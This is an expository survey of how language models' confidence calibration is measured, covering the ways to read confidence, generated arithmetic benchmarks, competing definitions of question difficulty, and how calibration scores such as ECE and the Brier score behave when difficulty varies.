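# How language models' confidence calibration varies with task difficulty and answer format

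## Confidence, calibration and the ways to read them from a model

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, computing at each step a probability for every token that could come next. It nearly always answers a question, and its right and wrong answers tend to sound equally fluent. *Confidence* is the probability that the model assigns to its own answer being correct. *Calibration* is how closely that confidence matches how often the answers are correct. When a model is well calibrated, users can judge from its confidence how far to trust an answer, even one that nobody can check yet, such as an economic forecast.

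The standard definition comes from work on image and document classifiers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated when

Pr(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

If a model gives a hundred answers, each with confidence 0.8, it is perfectly calibrated when eighty of them are correct. If only sixty are correct, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points; if ninety-five are, it is underconfident by 15. Over a whole set of questions, a model is overconfident if its mean confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if it is lower. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) extended this definition to language models that answer questions in free text.

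Calibration differs from accuracy. A model that gets 30 answers in 100 right and assigns a confidence of 0.3 to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the correct ones. Lin and colleagues separated calibration from accuracy by holding their model's answers fixed and scoring only the confidence. No finite test can check calibration exactly, because confidence is continuous and a test may contain a single answer at 0.8137 and none at 0.8138. Researchers therefore group answers with similar confidence into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct, though the choice of bins and scores creates further problems.

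### Four readings of one answer

Lin and colleagues illustrate the sources of confidence with the subtraction problem 952 − 55. In their example, GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, correctly answers 897. There are at least four ways to assign a confidence to that answer, and they may give different values.

| Source of confidence | Reading for 952 − 55 | Access it requires | What the number is about |
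|---|---|---|---|
| Answer logit | Probability of the tokens "897", normalized for length | Token probabilities | The wording of the answer |
| Indirect logit, or P(True) | Probability of "True" when the model judges the answer 897 | Token probabilities | The truth of the answer |
| Verbalized confidence | "61%" or "medium", written after the answer | Text only | The truth of the answer |
| Consistency-based confidence | Share of repeated samples that give 897 | Text only, but many samples | The stability of the answer |

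**Answer logit.** The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose that the model's vocabulary splits 897 into "8" and "97", and that these get 0.9 and 0.4. The product is 0.36. Longer answers multiply more factors and so come out lower whether or not they are true, which is why the usual practice is to take the geometric mean, here 0.6. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that this correction has little theory behind it. It amounts to assuming that long answers are, on average, no more uncertain than short ones. (Strictly, a logit is the raw score from which the model computes a probability. The calibration literature uses the word loosely, for the log-probability.)

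The bigger problem is that token probabilities measure confidence in one particular phrasing. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The token probability for "Paris" is 0.5, but the probability of the *meaning* is 0.9. Adding up the paraphrases works when there are two, but a complicated claim has far too many to list. Arithmetic suits this method about as well as any task, since there are few ways to phrase 897 beyond "The answer is 897". When the answer logit does badly on sums, paraphrase is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

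*Not All Flips Are Conformity (2026)*, a study of debates between models, notes that when a model writes out its working before it answers, the probability of the final answer token is conditional on that working, and so does not measure the model's uncertainty beforehand. If the working already ends in "= 897", the final 897 is nearly a copy, and its probability may be near 1 even when the working contains a mistake.

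The **indirect logit** method asks the model a second question, whether a proposed answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) show the model the original question and the proposed answer, offer the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and read the probability of the first, which they call P(True). "897" and "The answer is 897" are either both true or both false, so the probability is no longer split between paraphrases. Judging its own work is still difficult for the model. One explanation the researchers offer is that a model's own answers tend to lie close to its dividing line between valid and invalid, whereas a wrong answer from elsewhere is easier to spot. With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) for typical answers sat near 50% and was poorly calibrated. Worked examples improved calibration a good deal. On short-answer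 tasks, showing the model several of its other attempts alongside the one to be judged also helped.

**Verbalized confidence** is confidence that the model writes down, as a percentage or a word. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to do this by training it further on examples with suitable confidence labels; other researchers just ask the model for it. Like P(True), the number is about the claim and not its phrasing. But it is generated text, so the prompt can change it. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, had models judge whether texts were faithful to their sources and added a warning that the model had been overconfident in past evaluations. The warning alone cut calibration error by 4.5 percentage points on older models and 3.6 on newer ones, from starting errors of roughly 8 to 18%.

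Verbalized confidence used to have a poor reputation because it ran too high and clustered at round numbers. Hsiao found that, in recent GPT models, the subjectivity of a grading task affected verbalized confidence less than it affected token probabilities. This is encouraging, but the study excluded tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, so it doesn't show which measure is better for a problem like 952 − 55.

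**Consistency-based confidence.** Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. The share of answers that agree can then serve as the confidence. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten answers, seven of which agree, for a confidence of 0.7. Numerical answers are easy to count, but sentences must first be grouped by meaning. Kuhn and colleagues do this with a smaller model that puts two answers together if each implies the other. This measure is closely related to the answer logit, because with enough samples drawn at the model's unaltered probabilities, the share of answers that mean "Paris" approaches 0.9, the sum of the probabilities of its wordings.

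Repeated sampling can account for differences in wording, but a consistent answer can still be wrong. A model that makes a borrowing error and answers 907 in all ten samples gets a confidence of 1.0. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, state that their sampling method catches arbitrary errors, which change with the random seed, but does not help when a model is consistently wrong. Sampling also takes more compute, because drawing ten samples requires generating ten full answers.

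### Who can read what

The choice of method often depends first on access. Both logit methods need token probabilities, and the companies that sell closed models have been withdrawing them. According to Hsiao's survey, which runs to March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return them, o1 and GPT-5 do not, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 do so only in some configurations. Google stopped returning them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them. A developer in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message from OpenAI's interface: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

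The indirect logit can be approximated without access to token probabilities. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) includes a version that asks the model the true-or-false question repeatedly and counts how often it answers "True". Doing the same with the original question, and counting how often the answer recurs, gives consistency-based confidence. Comparing all four readings in their original form, though, mostly requires models with published weights or older closed models.

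### Confidence in an answer, uncertainty about a question

Suppose ten samples for 952 − 55 give 897 seven times, 907 twice and 887 once. The three answers have confidences of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the question has a single degree of spread. Researchers often measure this spread by entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is about 0.80 here. Entropy is zero when every sample agrees and grows as the answers scatter. In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) write confidence as C(x, s), which depends on the question x and one response s, and spread as U(x), which depends only on the question.

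If 907 came up seven times and 897 twice instead, the entropy would be the same. Entropy shows that the model is somewhat uncertain about the question, but not which answer is more doubtful. Lin, Trivedi and Sun found, as one would expect, that confidence predicts whether a given response is correct better than uncertainty does. Many studies blur this distinction by using an entropy over answers to predict whether one particular answer is right.

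Another question-level quantity is the probability that the model will answer the question correctly. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict this probability without seeing a proposed answer, and called it P(IK), for "I know". They estimated the target from thirty sampled answers per question. Yang and colleagues call the same target the model's expected accuracy, μ, and show how it differs from confidence in a single answer.

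Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 70% of samples, so μ = 0.7. A confidence of 0.7 then has zero squared error when scored against μ. But each answer is either correct or incorrect, so its ideal confidence is 1 or 0, and a confidence of 0.7 has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 when scored against single answers. This equals μ(1 − μ), the variance of correctness across samples, and Yang and colleagues prove that the two squared errors always differ by this variance. The same set of confidences can therefore look perfect in a study that scores them against a hundred samples per question and mediocre in a study that scores them against one.

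### Question formats and difficulty

A *single-answer* question, such as "What is 952 − 55?", has exactly one correct answer. A *multi-answer* question, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100", has several correct answers, any one of which is acceptable. A *multiple-choice* question lists the possible answers, as in "What is 952 − 55, (A) 887, (B) 897 or (C) 907?"

Grouping answers by meaning merges different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", but it should keep different answers, such as the primes 7 and 89, separate. When a question has many correct answers, a model can also be right by chance. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of naming a composite integer between 1 and 100, where picking integers at random succeeds about three times in four. A confidence of 0.75 would be well calibrated there, but it would reflect how easy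 the question is more than what the model has learned about composite numbers.

With lettered options, the answer is a single token, so its probability isn't split among different wordings. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest models were well calibrated in this format, and stressed that the model must see the options before it chooses.

A model's average calibration can hide opposite errors on easy and hard questions. If a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions and 30 of 100 hard ones right, and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, it is correct 60% of the time and meets the definition of perfect calibration. Yet it is underconfident by 30 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 30 on the hard ones. Differences in accuracy cause a related problem when comparing models. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, imagine two models that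 both give every answer a confidence of 1.0. The more accurate model gets the better calibration score, although both assign confidence in the same way.

A confidence method can fail because of a question's format alone. If ten samples for the prime-number question return ten different primes, every answer is correct, but consistency-based confidence gives each of them 0.1. Wang and colleagues tested fifteen methods on questions with between one and six correct answers. For nearly all the methods, confidence fell as the number of correct answers rose, while accuracy increased. P(True) and verbalized confidence don't have this flaw by design, since a model can in principle judge 7 to be a valid answer however many other primes it might have named. CalibratedMath, a suite of generated arithmetic questions that Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced in 2022, could be used to test whether they avoid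 it in practice, since it contains both single-answer and multi-answer questions at many levels of difficulty.

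## Building questions of known difficulty

A short program can write arithmetic questions, work out the answers and label each question with a difficulty level. For a subtraction question, the designer chooses how many digits each number should have and how to print it ("1000" or "1,000"). The program draws random integers of those lengths, such as 952 and 55, puts them into a template and computes 897. It can repeat this thousands of times, so researchers can measure a model's accuracy on one narrow kind of question almost as precisely as they like.

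CalibratedMath contains 21 tasks of this sort. Lin and colleagues split most of them into sub-tasks by number of digits and number format, and sorted the tasks into three groups.

| Group | Tasks | Sub-tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-subtract | 7 | 109 | "What is 14 + 27?"; "What is 10 more than 23,298?"; "What comes next: 4, 14, 24, 34?" |
| Multiply-divide | 8 | 71 | "What is 8 * 64?"; "What is 515 mod 8?"; "What is 15/24 in reduced form?" |
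| Multi-answer | 6 | 16 | "Name any perfect square smaller than 100?"; "Name two numbers that sum to 25?" |

The 196 sub-tasks are spread unevenly across question types. In Add-subtract, addition, subtraction and a reworded version of each ("What is 24 less than 96?") have 24 levels apiece, which account for 96 of the group's 109 sub-tasks. Three-step addition, such as 2 + 3 + 7, has one level. Multi-answer has only 16 sub-tasks, and six of those ask for a multiple of some number within a range, so an average over this group covers few kinds of question.

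To grade a question with one correct answer, the grader compares the model's answer with the stored one. For a question with many correct answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100", the grader has to check that the answer is prime and below 100, or look for it in the full list of 25. Researchers can also vary the number of correct answers, as Wang and colleagues do with questions that have 1, 2, 4 or 6.

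The digit and format settings describe how the program built a question. To measure how hard each sub-task was for GPT-3, Lin and colleagues asked it 100 questions from each and counted the correct answers. It correctly answered 59% of sums like 877 + 47, 19% of rounding problems like 57368 to the nearest 100, and none of the questions like "What is 247 less than 4895?" With 100 questions, a measured accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which is small enough to tell these sub-tasks apart.

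GPT-3's median accuracy across sub-tasks was 21% on Add-subtract and 65% on Multi-answer, and it did worst on Multiply-divide. Lin and colleagues also scored a constant baseline, which gives every answer the same confidence. The baseline's scores imply that GPT-3's *mean* accuracy was about 26% on Add-subtract, 57% on Multi-answer and 18% on Multiply-divide.

### Why the test needs easy and hard questions

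A constant confidence equal to a model's average accuracy is perfectly calibrated, even over a mixture of easy and hard questions. It stops being calibrated when the mixture changes, so testing whether a model adjusts its confidence to new questions requires groups of questions that differ in difficulty. A constant confidence of 26%, set using Add-subtract, is about 31 points too low on Multi-answer and 8.5 points too high on Multiply-divide. Multi-answer is therefore a much harder test, and a decent score on Multiply-divide is weaker evidence that a model adjusts its confidence.

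A model too weak for the questions also spoils the test. Lin and colleagues tried GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Both did so badly at arithmetic that they would have been reasonably calibrated if they had given 0% confidence on every question.

Standard questions can be too easy for newer models. *DirEAG* (2026), a study of stated confidence on mathematical word problems, used moderate-sized open models partly because the strongest ones may make too few mistakes on standard arithmetic benchmarks. If a model is right 99% of the time, a constant confidence of 99% is hard to improve on, and a researcher needs thousands of questions to collect a few dozen errors.

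Researchers can make generated tests harder by changing the generator's settings. In the algebra benchmark from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), changing one integer in the generator adds a harder level. *Reasoning Core* (2026), a suite of logic, planning and mathematics generators, has a continuous "difficulty knob" that adjusts properties such as proof depth or plan length.

The useful range can be very narrow, though. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that, without writing out any working, most of the models tested solve more than 90% of three-digit multiplications, but even frontier models can't solve five-digit ones. The multiplication levels in *Beyond Accuracy* have 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 15 digits, so perhaps only the four-digit level would give a good mixture of right and wrong answers for a model answering without working.

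At least four definitions of difficulty are in use, and the same questions can rank differently under each. The discussion so far has assumed a single agreed definition.

### A setting chosen by the designer

The simplest way to define difficulty is by the settings of the question generator. Under this definition, a sum of two six-digit numbers counts as harder than a sum of two three-digit numbers because the designer made it longer. This label is useful because it exists before any model has seen the question, is the same for every model, and doesn't require paying for thousands of answers.

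Generating questions at set difficulty levels sometimes works well. *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (2026) presents a generator of puzzles about the order and timing of events, with six difficulty levels. The correlation between level and accuracy averaged −0.96 across the models tested. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, fell from 67.5% at the easiest level to 29.5% at the hardest. But this correlation is based on average accuracy at each level, so individual questions within a level could still vary a great deal in difficulty.

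Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, point out that a model may solve 47 × 36 but fail on 89 × 67, although both are two-digit multiplications. They propose a finer measure than digit length called arithmetic load, which is the total number of digits in the two numbers multiplied by the number of non-zero digits. The load is 4 × 3 = 12 for 47 × 60 and 4 × 4 = 16 for 47 × 36. Load predicted accuracy fairly well across models, with an R² above 0.5, and accuracy was often close to zero once load passed 100. However, 89 × 67 also has a load of 16, so the measure can't distinguish the two problems in their original example.

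Length doesn't capture how much carrying a sum requires, which also affects its difficulty. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on 100 sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Many errors occurred at what the paper calls close carries, which are columns that add up to 9, where the model may carry when it shouldn't, or 10, where it may fail to carry. About a fifth of columns are close carries. If a model gets each one wrong independently with probability *p*, it gets a sum with *n* close carries right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.05, that is 77% for five close carries and 46% for fifteen. Bie and colleagues found that this formula often matched the pattern of errors closely, though not perfectly. Longer sums have more close carries on average, so length works as a rough measure of difficulty, but two sums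 of the same length can have very different numbers of them.

Adding a digit to the numbers in a sum can make it easier for a model, so digit count can misjudge difficulty. GPT-5 was noticeably more accurate when the numbers had a multiple of three digits, especially when they were long. Its tokenizer splits a long number into three-digit tokens from the left, with a shorter token for any remaining digits. Bie and colleagues suspect that these shorter tokens make the model misalign the two numbers. The pattern doesn't hold for models that split numbers into single digits.

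GPT-3's results on CalibratedMath were similarly surprising. The model correctly answered 67% of subtractions like 517 − 898, which have three-digit numbers and a negative answer, but only 44% of questions like "What is 7 less than 58?" In this comparison, the wording affected accuracy more than the size of the numbers did.

Difficulty settings are even less comparable between tasks. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of generated reasoning tasks, has easy and hard configurations for each task. Going from easy to hard cut the performance of OpenAI's o3-mini by 71.9% on code and 25.6% on algorithms, so "hard" evidently did not mean the same thing in both. *ArgGYM* (2026), a generated test of reasoning with conflicting arguments, describes its fifteen levels as increasing "structural richness rather than calibrated difficulty".

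### The tested model's own accuracy

Researchers can measure how hard questions are for a particular model by how often it gets them wrong. This failure rate captures the effects of wording, arithmetic carries and tokenization, even if nobody anticipated them. It is also the definition of difficulty closest to calibration, which compares a model's confidence with its accuracy.

Sorting questions by whether the model answered them correctly can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose a model has an even chance of being right on each of 100 questions, gives every answer a confidence of 0.5, and gets 50 right. It is perfectly calibrated. But if researchers label the 50 questions it missed "hard" and the other 50 "easy", the model appears overconfident by 50 percentage points on the hard questions and underconfident by 50 on the easy ones, purely because of the sorting. To avoid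 this, researchers have to estimate difficulty from different answers than the ones whose confidence they are scoring.

Lin and colleagues' sub-task accuracies offer a way around the problem, since the accuracy on 100 sampled questions can serve as the difficulty of the next question of that kind. But every question in a sub-task then gets the same value. In their example, 10 × 10 would get a low expected accuracy because most two-digit multiplications were hard for GPT-3. Sampling many answers to each question would fix this but would take many times more compute.

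Difficulty estimated by sampling a model's answers applies only to that model, however many samples researchers draw. A question that is hard for one model may be easy for another, so when researchers compare two models, "overconfident on hard questions" can refer to a different set of questions for each. Researchers also need to relabel the questions whenever a developer updates the model.

### The error rate of a population of models

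Pooling many models gives a scale that they can share. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, define the difficulty of a problem *p* for a set of models *M* as the share that get it wrong:

D(p) = (number of models in M that answer p incorrectly) / (number of models in M).

If difficulty is measured by error rate, a problem that six of eight models miss has a difficulty of 0.75. Item response theory, a more elaborate method from educational testing, estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability that a language model of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty β is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)). When every language model answers every question, this ranks the questions in the same order as their error rates. It is more useful when some answers are missing,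 because it can adjust for a question having been given mostly to weak models. Researchers can also make β depend on features of the question, such as the operations it requires, an approach that *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) traces back to the 1970s. They could then use the models' answers to estimate how much each of a question designer's settings affects difficulty.

Bao and colleagues compared what is hard for models with what is hard for people, using eight open models with between 8 and 70 billion parameters and 500 problems from each of two sets of competition mathematics, HARP and E2H-AMC. The rank correlation between the models' error rate and human-derived difficulty was 0.354 on HARP and 0.535 on E2H-AMC, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The two measures agree somewhat, but not closely enough to safely substitute one for the other.

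Other comparisons are less favourable. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) applied the Rasch model to the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks. Most human-based measures, such as school grade and question length, had little or no positive correlation with difficulty for the models. The number of reasoning steps correlated at 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another. These measures are mostly stand-ins for human difficulty, which may explain some of the mismatch. But *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used results from real students, including over 300 per question for a medical licensing exam, and also found poor agreement. Questions that were difficult for students were often trivial for the models.

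In *The Shared Word* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 Dutch word puzzles that all three human judgments had got wrong. Human ratings are therefore a poor way to decide which questions a model should be unsure about in a calibration test.

Bao and colleagues mainly asked whether a single model's confidence signals could reveal this shared difficulty. They left the model under study out of the population each time so that its own mistakes couldn't create a correlation. To measure one signal, *perturbation inconsistency*, they rewrote each problem in seven ways that preserved its meaning, for instance by reordering the premises or translating it into Chinese, and counted how many of the 21 pairs of answers disagreed. They also measured semantic entropy (the spread of meanings across repeated answers), the length of the solution in tokens, and the average entropy of the model's next-token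 probabilities. The table gives each signal's rank correlation with population difficulty, averaged over the available models.

| Signal | HARP, all problems | HARP, answered correctly | E2H-AMC, all problems | E2H-AMC, answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation inconsistency | 0.532 | 0.423 | 0.557 | 0.550 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.509 | 0.398 | 0.508 | 0.476 |
| Solution length | 0.573 | 0.481 | 0.489 | 0.588 |
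| Mean token entropy | 0.236 | 0.150 | 0.262 | 0.133 |

The columns for correctly answered problems are the most interesting. A signal could correlate with difficulty merely because it was high on wrong answers and hard problems produce more of those. Restricting the comparison to correct answers removes that explanation, and three of the four signals hold up well. In one HARP example, the model Qwen3-8B solved an equation in complex numbers that six of the eight models in the population got wrong. Across the seven rewordings, however, it gave the right option twice, a wrong one three times and no readable answer twice. It had got the original right, but not securely. (Unreadable answers count as disagreements, so some of this inconsistency may be a matter of formatting.)

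Among problems the models got wrong, the correlations dropped to between 0.14 and 0.21, probably because models mostly miss hard problems, which leaves less variation in difficulty to detect. Even so, these signals do little to distinguish a slip on an easy problem from a failure on a nearly impossible one.

Asking the model directly worked moderately well. Its ratings of problem difficulty from 1 to 5 had rank correlations of 0.466 on HARP and 0.390 on E2H-AMC, compared with 0.386 and 0.293 for its numerical estimates of its chance of success. The prompts asked for those estimates without showing the model an answer, so they apply to the question rather than to a particular answer. Rank correlations also don't measure calibration, because a model could put every problem in the right order and still be 30 points too confident on all of them.

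The population measure also has a weakness, because it depends on which models are in the population. When Bao and colleagues split their eight models into two groups of four, the groups' difficulty rankings correlated at 0.849 on E2H-AMC but only 0.519 on HARP. Across all 35 ways of dividing the models, the median correlation on HARP was lower, at 0.463, and the minimum was 0.371. Because the rankings on HARP vary this much between groups of models, the measure's weak correlation with human difficulty there must be partly noise. Using more models would help, but the scale would still become outdated. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained simple classifiers to read difficulty from the internal activations of 60 models. The classifiers recovered human-labelled difficulty easily but had much more trouble with difficulty based on models' performance,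 which became even harder to recover as one model improved through further training.

A shared scale also misses difficulty that is specific to the model being tested. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) grouped questions by how many of three other models had solved them. Within these groups, a randomly chosen correct answer had higher verbalized confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 74% of the time. If confidence reflected only shared difficulty, the figure would be about 50%.

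### The best score anyone could achieve

Some questions are hard because the answer is uncertain, however much the answerer knows. Nobody can predict the roll of a fair die more than one time in six. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, use this kind of uncertainty to define difficulty as

difficulty = 1 − (probability that the best possible answer is correct).

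For the die, that is 5/6. Their LifeEval test applies the definition to guesses about a person's age at death, using probabilities from official US life tables. Guessing the age to within 20 years is easy for a man who has already reached 80, while guessing it to within one year from a person's sex alone is very hard. The scale is continuous, doesn't depend on any set of models or human judges, and gives the exact confidence an ideally informed answerer should report.

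Defining difficulty as the uncertainty an ideal answerer would have requires questions whose true probabilities are known, and these are rare outside games of chance and large statistical tables. The definition also ignores everything that makes a question hard for a less than ideal answerer, such as not remembering the life tables. This is clearest in arithmetic, where a perfect calculator would get every sum right with certainty, so 2 + 3 and the sum of two 100-digit numbers both have a difficulty of zero.

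## Scoring calibration when difficulty varies

Researchers commonly use five scores to summarize a model's confidences and graded answers on questions of known difficulty. In the formulas below, p is the model's confidence in one answer, y is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if not, and N is the number of answers. To compute ECE or MAD, researchers first sort the answers into bins by confidence. For each bin, n is the number of answers, conf is their mean confidence, and acc is the share that are correct.

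- Expected calibration error: ECE = Σ (n/N) × |acc − conf|, summed over the bins
- Mean absolute deviation: MAD = (1/K) × Σ |acc − conf|, summed over K bins that hold equal numbers of answers
- Signed overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy
- Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)², summed over the answers
- AUROC = Pr(p₁ > p₀) + ½ Pr(p₁ = p₀), where p₁ is the confidence of a randomly chosen correct answer and p₀ that of a randomly chosen wrong one

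ECE and MAD measure the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy within each bin. MAD is ECE with equal-count bins, which all carry the same weight. Neither shows whether the model was overconfident or underconfident, so Michael and colleagues also report signed overconfidence. Their eleven models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, so they were overconfident by 9 points on average. Signed overconfidence can hide miscalibration, because an error of +30 points on some questions can cancel an error of −30 on others.

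AUROC measures how well a model's confidence ranks its correct answers above its wrong ones. It depends only on the order of the confidence values, so halving them all leaves it unchanged. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) counts ties as half, as in the formula above, so a model that gives every answer the same confidence gets 0.5, no better than chance.

Training can lower a model's ECE without improving its AUROC. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found this with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for the squared error of its stated confidence. The model kept using a few high confidence values and only changed how often it used each.

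The Brier score measures both calibration and ranking. All five scores evaluate one answer at a time, but questions with several correct answers can also require scoring whole sets of answers.

### How the choice of bins changes the result

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) reports that the most popular version of ECE uses 15 equal-width bins, each spanning about 7 percentage points of confidence. Modern models tend to give high confidences, so most answers fall in the last few bins. Those bins then get nearly all the weight and empty bins contribute nothing, as *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) points out.

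When many answers fall in the same bin, overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel. Suppose a model answers 500 questions with a confidence of 0.92 and gets 99% right, then answers another 500 with a confidence of 0.99 and gets 92% right. With ten equal-width bins, all 1,000 answers fall between 0.9 and 1.0. Their mean confidence and accuracy are both 95.5%, so ECE is 0, even though the model is more confident in the less accurate half of its answers. Two equal-count bins would separate the halves and give an ECE of 0.07.

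Equal-count bins are narrower where answers are dense and wider where they are sparse, so a handful of answers at 20% confidence may end up in the same bin as many at 60%. Michael and colleagues used ten equal-width bins plus an eleventh for confidences of exactly 100%, which separates claims of certainty from claims of 95% confidence.

Small samples cause a different problem by making well-calibrated models look worse than they are. Suppose a model gives 50% confidence to each of the 20 answers in a bin, and each answer has a 50% chance of being right. By chance, the share of correct answers will differ from 50% by about 9 percentage points on average. ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, so a bin above 50% can't offset one below it. If all the bins were like this, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.09. With 200 answers per bin, it would still be about 0.03.

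Roelofs and colleagues demonstrated this bias by simulating a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 answers and 15 equal-width bins each time. ECE was systematically too high. The bias was most severe for perfectly calibrated models, and equal-count bins reduced it. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives upper bounds on the bias for both kinds of bin and the number of bins that minimizes it.

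Roelofs and colleagues' remedy is a version of ECE that uses as many equal-count bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. To test it, they used it to choose among three methods of recalibration (adjusting a model's confidences after training) for each of ten image classifiers. They then compared these choices with the ones based on their best estimate of the true calibration error. Standard ECE led to the same choice as this estimate for three classifiers, and the new version did for seven.

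Dividing a test by difficulty makes ECE's small-sample bias worse, because each level has fewer answers. If a CalibratedMath sub-task has 100 questions and a researcher uses ten equal-count bins, each bin holds ten answers. A perfectly calibrated model with confidences near 50% would then have an ECE of about 0.12. Signed overconfidence needs no bins, and its random errors can be positive or negative, so it is the safer score for difficulty levels with few answers.

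### One test, two levels, three models

The table compares three models on the same test as before, which has 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. Each model gets 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones right, and the models differ only in their confidence. The table assumes that answers with different confidences fall in different bins.

| Confidence on easy / hard questions | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Overconfidence on easy / hard questions |
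|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | −30 / +30 points |
| 70% / 50% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.81 | −20 / +20 points |
| 90% / 30% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0 / 0 points |

The 60/60 model has a perfect ECE because its opposite errors fall in the same bin and cancel. The 70/50 model's confidence is closer to its accuracy at both difficulty levels, but its ECE is 0.20 because its errors fall in separate bins. Pooled ECE therefore gives the better score to the less informative model. Signed overconfidence for the whole test can't distinguish the three models, since it is zero for all of them.

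The difference matters when a user has to choose which answers to check. Each model makes 80 mistakes, 70 of them on hard questions. With the 70/50 model, a user who checks only the answers below 60% confidence finds 70 of the 80. The 60/60 model's confidence scores don't help the user choose.

One argument for the 60/60 model is that its answers given at 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. But the 70/50 model is easy to correct. A researcher who has seen enough of its answers can replace 70% with 90% and 50% with 30%, which turns it into the 90/30 model. No such rule can help the 60/60 model, because a rule that uses only the confidence value must give every 60% answer the same new value.

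Grimbly's results on translated exam questions show the same asymmetry in practice. Recalibrating the models' confidence in 16 African languages cut ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05, but it didn't help users decide which answers to trust, because it kept the answers in the same order of confidence. If the models answered only the questions they were most confident about, and kept their error rate as low as in English, they could answer about 7.5% of the questions both before and after recalibration.

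MAD for the 60/60 model depends on how the scoring program handles ties, because all 200 confidences are equal and the program must divide them into equal-count bins. If it shuffles the questions first, MAD will be near 0. If the file lists the easy questions first and the program makes two bins in that order, MAD will be 0.30. Verbalized confidence often has many ties, since models tend to give round numbers, so anyone reporting MAD should say how they handled ties.

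The straightforward remedy is to report results for each difficulty level. The last column of the table ranks the models correctly and shows the direction of each error.

### What the Brier score is made of

The Brier score gets the order right without any information about difficulty levels, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose a model gives every answer in a set the confidence c and gets a share a of them right. Each correct answer adds (1 − c)² and each wrong one adds c², so the Brier score is

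a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = a − 2ac + c² = a(1 − a) + (a − c)².

The first term, a(1 − a), depends only on accuracy. The second, (c − a)², is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, which is zero when the two are equal. The constant baseline for CalibratedMath follows this formula.

The formula also applies to a single answer with probability a of being right, and its expected score is lowest when the model reports exactly a. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) defines a score as *strictly proper* if, as here, reporting anything other than one's best estimate makes the expected score worse. ECE is not proper. A model with enough information to report 90% on some questions and 30% on others does no worse under ECE by reporting 60% on all of them.

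Real models use many confidence values, but the formula holds separately for each group of answers that share one. Averaged over all the answers, it gives

Brier score = average of a(1 − a) + average of (a − c)²,

where a and c now belong to each answer's group. The average of a(1 − a) is the variance in correctness that remains within the groups. By the law of total variance, it equals the overall variance minus the variance between groups. If A is the overall accuracy, then

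Brier score = average of (a − c)² − average of (a − A)² + A(1 − A).

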